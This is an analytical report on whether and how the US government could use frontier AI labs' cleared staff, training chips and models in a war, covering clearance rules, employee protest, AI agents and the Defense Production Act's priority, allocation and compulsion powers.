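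Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, limit interim access. It normally lasts no more than a year, and DCSA can grant it only if nothing in the person's record raises a concern. Interim Secret access doesn't cover nuclear weapons data, NATO information or communications security material. For the most sensitive intelligence, the agency that controls it decides whether to accept an interim clearance, and some agencies also require a polygraph.

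Federal rules stop labs from clearing a large reserve of staff before a war, though having one would be safer. A contractor may request clearances only for the minimum number of employees its contracts require, and may not use the requests to build a "cache of cleared employees". A lab with 20 people on its Pentagon deployment therefore can't clear another 300 in case of war with China.

Labs have two legal ways to get some of the same benefit. They can hire people who already have clearances. The Performance Accountability Council found that DCSA takes about two days to approve moves within the Pentagon's part of the system. Contractors have roughly 984,000 people enrolled in DCSA's continuous vetting, which checks cleared workers' records automatically. Labs can also rotate staff through classified projects. An employee who no longer needs access but stays at the company can usually regain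 it without a new investigation, as long as the old one is still current. If OpenAI rotated 20 new engineers onto its Pentagon deployment each year, it might have 60 people ready after three years, with no more than 20 on the job at a time.

A large war would bring a rush of clearance applications, and DCSA's queue is already growing. Pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. But 200 urgent cases from a lab would be only about 0.1 percent of that queue, and officials could easily move them to the front. A company that had never done classified work would have more trouble because it would first need a facility clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months.

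### Staff who aren't US citizens

People who aren't US citizens, including permanent residents, can't get a security clearance or interim access. The main exception is a Limited Access Authorization, which lets a foreign citizen see specified information up to the Secret level for one program or project, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*.

The exception is too narrow to help a lab much. It covers rare cases where a foreign citizen has unusual skills that a contract urgently needs and no suitable U.S. citizen is readily available. A leading AI researcher might well qualify. But the authorization doesn't cover intelligence information, which would rule out much of the work in the Maven Smart System. The government must also have approved any information the person would see for release to their own country, a requirement that a British engineer might meet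 but that would almost certainly exclude a Chinese one. The lab also needs a senior program official's endorsement, and the applicant goes through the type of investigation used for Top Secret even though they can't get access to anything above Secret.

The labs don't publish the share of their researchers who are US citizens, so outsiders can't say how many people this excludes. Counting researchers born or educated abroad would overstate the number, because some have since become citizens and can apply like any other citizen.

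| Lab staff | What they could do first | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared engineers on a Pentagon deployment | Classified work at a command | Days |
| People who once had access and are still eligible | Classified work up to their old level | Days to weeks |
| Other US citizens with simple backgrounds | Secret work on an interim clearance | About a month |
| US citizens with complicated backgrounds | Classified work on a final clearance | Eight months or more |
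| Permanent residents | Unclassified work, up to Impact Level 5 | Days to weeks |
| Other foreign citizens | Work with public or low-sensitivity data | Days |

These waits are estimates, and they assume that the lab already has a facility clearance and that nobody refuses.

Foreign researchers could still contribute a lot by doing unclassified work to improve a model. But in a war with China, a lab might restrict its Chinese staff's access even to unclassified work, which would also hurt its civilian research.

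### Fitting a model and training the next one

The military may first want different staff from those a lab needs to train its next model. Researchers train a new model by choosing the data and design, running small experiments to predict how a large training run will turn out, and keeping the large run going. Engineers adapt an existing model to military use by connecting it to the military's documents and software, writing test questions, correcting the mistakes it makes with jargon, and getting it running on whatever chips the secure building has.

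Some lab staff have skills useful for both commercial and military work. Those who refine a model after its main training run, using examples and feedback so that it follows instructions well, could use the same skills to adapt it to intelligence reports. Engineers who make models run efficiently serve both commercial and military users. Researchers who write tests or build safety classifiers are also useful to both.

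The contract papers that The Intercept obtained suggest that the Pentagon mostly wants people who refine and evaluate models. OpenAI would need these people, more than those who plan very large training runs, to test and refine its "mission models".

If a lab had 60 people refining new models for release and sent 20 of them to military work, its next training run could continue on schedule, but losing a third of that team might delay the model's release to customers by a month or two. If the lab instead sent 20 engineers who help companies install its products, the next model would hardly be affected, but some commercial customers would get worse service.

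A long war might change which staff the military wanted. If the Pentagon asked for a new model trained for cyber operations, the lab would have to use the people who run its largest training jobs. They could do most of this work on unclassified data, so citizenship and clearances would matter less than they do for the engineers at a command. But it would set back the lab's next commercial model much more than sending engineers to a command would.

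Integrators can reduce the number of lab staff the military needs. A cleared Palantir engineer can connect a model to Maven without help from the people who trained it, but she usually can't change the model or explain why a new version fails at a task the old one did well.

### Would staff refuse?

Protest in 2026 was smaller than in 2018 and had less effect. The letter opposing classified work at Google had more than 600 signatures, according to the Washington Examiner, but Google made the deal anyway. In 2018, about 4,000 people signed the letter that helped end Google's part in Project Maven. Google now has well over 100,000 employees, so the 600 signers were less than 1 percent of its staff. They would matter more if many of them were AI researchers.

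In 2018, employees argued that they hadn't signed up to work with the military, as Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) recalled. That argument has also become weaker, because anyone who has joined OpenAI or Google since early 2025 could have known that the company had dropped its old ban or pledge.

OpenAI lost at least one senior employee over its February agreement. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware, wrote that she had resigned on "principle", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Her concerns included how the company handled the deal. There is no public count of people who left quietly or turned down a job offer because of the agreement. About a dozen people resigned in the Maven protest.

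Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in court, and OpenAI told the government it opposed the supply-chain risk designation. This is weak evidence that they would refuse wartime work. Someone who thinks the government treated Anthropic unfairly, or who opposes fully autonomous weapons, could still be glad to help defend military networks against an attack.

Some officials expect enough people to volunteer out of patriotism. The Navy Innovation Unit, a new reserve program, advertised on social media and received about 300 applications for 10 places (Harper, 2026, *Navy’s new innovation unit seen as key pipeline*). Ben Kohlmann, the assistant secretary of the Navy in charge of the reserves, took the response as a sign of "a lot of desire amongst the American public to serve". The unit is also drawing on 15 existing reservists who work at Silicon Valley companies.

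The Navy had thirty applicants for each place, which is a good response but weak evidence about lab engineers. It wanted founders and chief executives to serve part-time as fairly senior officers, and it hasn't said how many applicants came from frontier labs. An engineer might like that offer and still refuse a year in a windowless room in Hawaii.

The Iran war didn't end the protests. Kalinowski resigned about a week after the bombing began, and the Google employees sent their letter the same spring. But this only partly tests whether a war would end them, because the United States chose to start that one. If China attacked American bases and killed thousands of people, many engineers who objected in 2026 would probably see military work differently. Others might object more strongly, particularly if they thought AI was making a nuclear war more likely.

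A lab needs only a minority of its staff to agree, so opposition would matter most when combined with the other limits. Suppose a lab wants 200 people for classified work and has 1,000 with suitable skills, of whom 600 are US citizens. It can fill the jobs if half of those citizens are willing, which gives it 300 candidates, but not if only a quarter are, which gives it 150. These figures are invented, but they show how a lab could run short even if most of its employees never signed a protest letter.

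Protest could also hurt a lab's other work. An employee who objects to military work can refuse a transfer and keep her old job, but she might resign instead, even if the lab never planned to move her. A competitor with different policies may then hire her. Lab managers probably worry more about losing a few of their best researchers than about a protest letter with hundreds of signatures.

### What AI agents change

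AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, may let a lab spare more staff for military work. If its agents can write code and run experiments, the lab needs fewer people for each project or can take on more projects with the same people.

The saving would probably differ by job. If agents could watch a training run but couldn't get a model working on unfamiliar chips, a lab could more easily spare the people who watch its training runs than the engineers who get models running for customers, but a new classified site would need the engineers more.

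The time that agents save is also a poor guide to how many people a lab could lose. Suppose tasks of two to four hours fill 40 percent of a researcher's week, and agents complete half of them. She saves 20 percent of her time, minus whatever she spends checking their work. Across a team of ten, that equals the work of one or two people. The lab would still lose research if those people left, because the researchers probably already use the saved time to run more experiments.

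A count of hours saved also leaves out some of what makes an experienced researcher valuable, such as noticing that a result looks wrong. Losing such a person could even set a lab back more as agents improve, because if she directs dozens of agents and leaves for a military command, someone else has to take over all that work.

Agents also need chips. If each researcher's agents used 10 chips around the clock, 1,000 researchers would need 10,000 chips. If the military took a large share of a lab's chips along with some of its staff, the lab would have fewer agents to cover for them.

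## What could the government compel, and do existing ties make that more likely?

If a lab refused to lend the military its chips or staff, the government's main legal tool would be the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. The government could fairly easily use the act to put military requests ahead of those from a lab's other customers. It is much less certain that the act would let the government take over a training cluster or make a lab rebuild a model. Existing ties matter because some of a company's grounds for refusing an order depend on what it has already sold.

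### Priority, compelled contracts and allocation

Agencies use the Act's priority power every day. When an agency puts a rating on a contract, the company must fill that order before ordinary commercial ones. Most rated orders carry a "DO" rating. A "DX" rating, which the Pentagon keeps for its most urgent programs, puts an order ahead of DO orders too. *Defense Production Act Lapse*, an alert from the law firm Haynes Boone, cites a GAO finding that agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders from fiscal year 2018 to 2024, or roughly 1,000 a day. Rozenshtein points out that agencies already use this power to buy software and IT services, so a rated order for a lab's model wouldn't be very new.

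The president can also require a company to accept a contract it doesn't want, as long as he finds it capable of doing the work.

The broadest power is allocation, which lets the president divide up materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. The government used it in the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. The Commerce Department's rules provide for set-asides, which require a company to reserve capacity before it receives any rated order; directives, which require it to do or stop doing something; and allotments, which cap how much of something may go to a given use. A set-aside would reserve computing for the military in advance, which the labs' published contracts don't do.

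Suppose a lab has 40,000 chips serving customers. Under a rated order, it runs the military's requests before those from businesses. Under a compelled contract, it has to start serving a military command it had turned down. Under an allocation, it might have to keep 5,000 chips free for the military starting tomorrow, whether or not the military has sent any requests.

The government has much less practice with compelled contracts and allocation than with priority orders. Rozenshtein cites a finding by James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest court, that the government has barely used allocation since the Korean War. None of these powers lets the government draft engineers. An order binds the company, but its employees can still resign.

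In a 2023 executive order, since rescinded, President Biden used a different part of the Act, its information-gathering power, to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights (the numbers that make up a model). Rozenshtein thinks this precedent makes it harder for a lab to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. But the order used that power only to require reports, which is a much smaller demand than making a lab hand over chips.

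### What a company may refuse

The Commerce Department's regulation on rated orders, 15 C.F.R. 700.13, generally requires a company to accept them, at the same prices and terms it gives comparable customers. The company must answer in writing within 15 working days for a DO order and 10 for a DX order. For some emergency orders, the deadline can be as short as six hours.

A company must turn down a delivery date it can't meet, but it has to offer the earliest date it can. Suppose the Pentagon sends a cloud company a rated order on March 1 for 2,000 chips, ready for Secret work on April 1. The company can't use existing commercial bookings as a reason to refuse, because the rating gives the military priority for the chips. But if its only suitable chips are in a building that needs eight months of work before it can hold Secret data, the company should reject the April date and offer November,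 because the rating doesn't shorten that work.

The regulation also lets a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company doesn't supply. The company may also reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. If it has sold some in that time, it must accept rated orders up to roughly the share it sold.

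Officials presumably wrote the own-use exception for factories, but it fits a training cluster fairly well. A lab that uses a cluster only to train its own models could argue that it has never sold time on it, but a cloud company couldn't, because its business is renting out chips.

These grounds offer limited protection, because the Commerce Department can direct a company to accept an order anyway. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier lab, but its managers would take the risk of prison more seriously. A lab that objected would therefore probably comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, as Charlie Bullock, a researcher who has studied how the Act applies to AI, expects. A judge can grant one within days.

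A lab might welcome a rated order, since the Act protects a company from damages for anything it does or fails to do because of the order. If a lab wants to help in a war but has promised 10,000 chips' worth of service to a bank, a rated order lets it delay the bank's work without paying for breach of contract. If the government does compel a lab in the future, the lab may therefore have privately agreed to it.

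### Three demands on a lab

| Demand | Likely legal route | Best ground for refusing | What existing ties could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call on an existing model | Rated order | The Pentagon won't accept the lab's regular terms | The lab may already have accepted "any lawful use" |
| Use of a training cluster | Rated order to the chips' owner, or allocation | The owner uses the cluster only for itself | The owner may have rented similar chips to others |
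| A model retrained without its limits | Compelled contract | The lab doesn't supply such a model | The lab may have built special military versions |

The government's case is strongest when it wants an existing model sooner. Rozenshtein considers its power to move to the front of a lab's queue well established. That power also partly determines who would wait if a classified cloud region filled up. Every customer there works for the government in some way, so a DX order would come before a DO order, and an unrated order would come last.

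The terms of sale are more contentious. If the government used the Act to get Claude without Anthropic's two limits, as Hegseth threatened in February 2026, it could argue that it was asking for the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the product, and that it doesn't offer Claude without them to anyone. It could also cite the rule about regular terms of sale. According to Rozenshtein, Bullock thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein himself sees a slight advantage for the government because the allocation power explicitly covers conditions. A lab that has already agreed to "any lawful use" can no longer make Anthropic's arguments.

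The government could avoid some of these arguments over a training cluster by sending its order to whoever owns the chips. Suppose a lab rents 50,000 chips and the Pentagon sends the cloud company a rated order for 10,000 of them. The cloud company would have to fill the Pentagon's order first, and the Act would protect it if the lab sued for breach of contract. The lab would lose the chips without receiving an order it could contest, though it could still ask a court to stop the government. xAI, which owns its Colossus 2 site, would receive the order itself and could at least try to invoke the own-use exception.

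To control how chips are distributed across the civilian market, the president would first have to find that they are scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the military's needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting normal civilian supply. Advanced AI chips might well meet this test in a long war with China. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition on using Title I, the part of the Defense Production Act that holds all these powers. The Act itself requires them only for controlling general distribution, which would explain how agencies can issue about 1,000 rated orders a day.

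Even with a lawful order for a computing cluster, the military would need the owner's staff to help run it, and classified work would still have to wait for a secure building.

Retraining raises the hardest legal question, because it isn't clear that the government can force a company to supply something it doesn't normally make. Baker notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security believe it can. He argues that if Congress had meant to grant this power, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". Rozenshtein adds that the Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers based on unclear wording, as when it struck down the core of the administration's emergency tariffs.

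The government could argue that retraining Claude counts as a service under the Defense Production Act, which defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item. But courts might consider the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests, reasoning that the FBI wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give it. The government would have a better case against a lab than it had against Apple, because the Act expressly allows some compulsion and the older law in the Apple cases didn't.

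Government compulsion could also raise a free speech issue. If choosing how a model behaves is an editorial choice, forcing a lab to train away the model's refusals might make the lab express views it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

Existing contracts may matter most for this demand. OpenAI's agreement includes testing and refining "mission models". If OpenAI delivers several of these, it will have trouble arguing that adapting a model for the Pentagon is a service it doesn't perform. A lab that has sold only its public model would have a better argument. OpenAI would also struggle to claim that it doesn't offer engineering help, since it already sells the work of its forward-deployed engineers at a military command.

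The government may not need to win any of these cases. Baker writes that the mere availability of a legal power can be "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation". That leverage failed in February 2026, when Anthropic refused and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk instead of testing the Act in court. But Anthropic was defending two principles it had made public. A lab that was quietly asked for 5,000 chips and reminded of what the law allows might give in.

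### Voluntary agreements and the executive reserve

The Act also lets competitors make voluntary agreements to plan with officials how to meet a defense need. Companies that follow the plan have a legal defense against antitrust suits. The Attorney General must find that the same goal can't be achieved in a way that restricts competition less.

Shipping companies already have such an agreement, the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement. They promise part of their capacity for wartime use in return for priority in carrying military cargo in peacetime. Under a similar agreement for computing, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle could decide which of them would supply the first 20,000 chips, at what price, and which customers would wait. Without the Act's protection, the four competitors would risk violating antitrust law by meeting to divide up customers.

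An agreement like this takes time. FEMA's agreement on medical supplies took effect in August 2020, about five months after the president declared the pandemic a national emergency. The labs and cloud companies could have one ready before a war if they started work on it in peacetime, perhaps in the working group that OpenAI announced in March 2026. There is no public sign that anyone has begun this work.

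The Act also provides for a reserve of business executives who volunteer and train for government jobs in an emergency. If the Pentagon began allocating chips, it would need people who know how data centres work, and a manager who had run clusters for Google could be very useful. Calling her up wouldn't put Google's engineers on military projects, because she would be working on the government's plans. She would also need to stay out of decisions that affected Google, as members of Detachment 201 must with their own companies. There is no public sign that anyone from a frontier lab belongs to this reserve.

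Finally, the government can offer money under Title III of the Act, which covers loans, purchases and subsidies. The second Trump administration has used Title III heavily. Since 2025 it has invoked it for minerals and energy, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries on October 8, 2026. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included about $30.4 billion for the Act, and the Congressional Research Service highlights chemicals, strategic materials, and missiles and munitions among the uses. Title III could also help pay for secure data halls, which a rated order can't produce. But purchases and subsidies totaling more than $50 million for one industrial shortfall currently require an act of Congress.

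### Is the law still in force?

The Act is in force as of early December 2026, but its main powers expire on December 11. They were due to expire on September 30, and Congress renewed them for only ten weeks.

| Date | What happened | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Most of the powers lapsed | None |
| November 2025 | Congress revived them in a spending law | January 30, 2026 |
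| December 2025 | Congress extended them in the annual defense act | September 30, 2026 |
| September 2, 2026 | Trump signed a stopgap spending law that extended them again | December 11, 2026 |

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) and its February update, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), give the dates for the two 2025 extensions. In the stopgap law, Congress changed the act's expiry date but not its powers. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the law passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48.

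According to GovCon Wire, the stopgap law also prevents agencies from starting projects that had no funding in fiscal year 2026, which could delay some of the Pentagon's new data centres. The government has to pay for what it orders under the Act, so an office without a budget can make little use of a priority rating.

Congress will likely extend the powers again, because it can easily attach an extension to a bill it has to pass anyway. On December 3, Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that the Senate's majority leader had taken a step toward passing a new stopgap and the annual defense bill together. Each kind of bill has carried an extension in the past 14 months. The next extension may also be short, since Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that senators expected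 a stopgap lasting only until February or March. Talks could also fail, as they did in the autumn of 2025, when the powers lapsed for about six weeks.

A longer renewal has stalled. H.R. 7688, Congress' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would extend the Act to September 2031 and change the priority power. Members of both parties introduced it on February 25, and the House Committee on Financial Services backed it 41 to 0 and reported it to the full House on April 15. According to the Congressional Research Service, no one had introduced a matching Senate bill by mid-August. In June, House members proposed amendments to add parts of H.R. 7688 to the annual defense bill. One, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), contained H.R. 7688's new limits on the priority power. Another, House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have renewed the Act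 to 2031 without changing it.

H.R. 7688 would let the government use the priority and allocation powers only when "necessary" for national defense, instead of "necessary or appropriate". The Congressional Research Service says the bill would also limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. But this condition appears in the bill's passage about controlling a material's general distribution, so a court might decide that ordinary rated orders don't require an emergency.

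These limits would make little difference in a war with China, because the president could quickly declare a national emergency. They would matter more in a peacetime dispute like the one with Anthropic. The bill also loosens the law in one respect, by letting agencies waive regulations to speed up purchases of "critical technologies". If AI counts as a critical technology, officials might waive the rules that let a lab refuse an order.

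### Ratings that survive a lapse

If the Act lapses, contracts that agencies have already rated keep their priority. Haynes Boone explains that the Act's expiry clause protects the performance of any contract or obligation that began before the powers ended. The Act's protection from damages never expires, so a company can keep delaying commercial customers to fill a rated order placed before the lapse without owing them damages.

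During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts or add a rating to an unrated one, but they can arguably still place new rated orders under a broad contract that was already rated. If a cloud company signed a rated contract in June for computing "as needed" and the Act lapsed on December 11, a command could probably still order another 1,000 chips under that contract in January and go ahead of commercial customers. A command with an unrated contract would have to wait for Congress to renew the Act to get that priority. Companies could also keep planning together, because the Act's section on voluntary agreements is permanent.

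No public document shows a rating on any of the labs' agreements. This is fairly weak evidence that they are unrated, because the Pentagon routinely rates many contracts and its daily announcements don't normally mention ratings.

A rating could also reach a lab through its partners. A company with a rated order must pass the rating on to the suppliers it needs to fill that order. If the Army's software contract with Palantir is rated, Palantir might have to place a rated order with a lab for use of its model, and the lab would have to put that order first. The same could happen through Amazon or Microsoft. A lab that works through an integrator therefore isn't necessarily less exposed to the Act than one with its own Pentagon contract.

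### Will close ties lead to state control?

Some writers expect the ties between the labs and the government to grow into government control. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought a startup could neither protect such a system from Chinese spies nor be trusted to control it. He expected the labs to join the project more or less voluntarily, not to be seized by the military. They might form a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, perhaps through defense contracts, and their leading researchers would then move to a secure site.

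In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis expected the government to gain control of the labs gradually, through oversight, security rules and contracts, to avoid the legal and political difficulties of buying or seizing them.

Cheng and Katzke's account fits 2026 better so far, given how the government has treated Anthropic and that the company released Mythos under an agreement with the administration. The Pentagon's small prototype agreements are nothing like the vast state project Aschenbrenner predicted, though his forecast runs until 2028.

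Full nationalization would need more than the Defense Production Act. The original Act let the government requisition property, but that power expired in 1953. President Truman seized steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. A president who wanted the government to own a lab would probably have to buy it or persuade Congress to pass a new law.

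A government purchase of part of a lab is less far-fetched. H.R. 7688 would bar the government from acquiring shares under the Act if it would then hold 15 percent or more of a company. The bill would also require officials to try to sell any shares acquired under the Act as soon as commercially feasible. The committee presumably wrote these rules because it thought someone might want to use the Act this way.

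In one of the two endings of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the president uses the Act to move most of the lagging labs' computing power to the leader in the race to build advanced AI. This would take far more chips from those labs than any Pentagon contract has, and most would go to AI research instead of military operations. In that scenario, existing ties mainly affect which lab the government favours.

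*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that the US government should not launch a crash project of this kind, because China would notice it and might sabotage it before it succeeded. That argument also gives officials a reason to prefer quiet contracts to an open takeover.

Libertarian critics worry more about the law than about AI. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a tool for wartime mobilisation into a general means of intervening in the economy. If he's right, the government could start directing the labs without a war or a dramatic advance in AI, as long as it had a goal it could call national defense. But his complaint is mainly about subsidies, which companies usually accept gladly.

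Willing suppliers arguably make compulsion unnecessary. After Anthropic refused its terms, the Pentagon could more easily buy from other companies than force Anthropic to supply it. The government also seems to save the Act for shortages. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) reported in June that Trump had invoked it after the Iran war ran down American stocks, including interceptor missiles. The Pentagon had no shortage of companies willing to sell it a language model.

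This case is weaker for chips and researchers, because a lab that lends them may fall behind its competitors. Each lab might help if the others did too, but refuse to go first. A rated order or an allocation that covered all of them could solve that problem, so the government might need to compel the labs even if all five were patriotic. A voluntary agreement could also solve it, if the companies had negotiated it before the war.

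Close ties could instead give the labs bargaining power. A military that has built its planning around one model can't easily threaten the model's maker. The dispute with Anthropic offers some support for this, since the Pentagon needed months to stop using Claude and the NSA kept Mythos despite the ban. But Anthropic had the closest operational ties of any lab and still lost its defense business. Now that the Pentagon has models from three other labs, each of those labs probably has less bargaining power.

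Events over the next few years could help settle this. The case for expecting state direction would be stronger if the government puts a set-aside on commercial chips in peacetime, buys a stake in a lab, or uses defense contracts to control what a lab does for its civilian customers. If labs instead sign paid agreements to provide a fixed amount of computing in a war, and the government gets through its next serious shortage of classified computing without invoking the Act, compulsion will look much less necessary. The best evidence that labs have bargaining power would be a lab refusing a demand for chips and keeping its Pentagon business. Agreement on easier matters, such as contract wording, would be weaker evidence.

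Existing ties probably make compulsion legally easier but less often necessary. The government would be most likely to need it to get a large share of the country's training chips, and the first such order would probably go to a cloud company.
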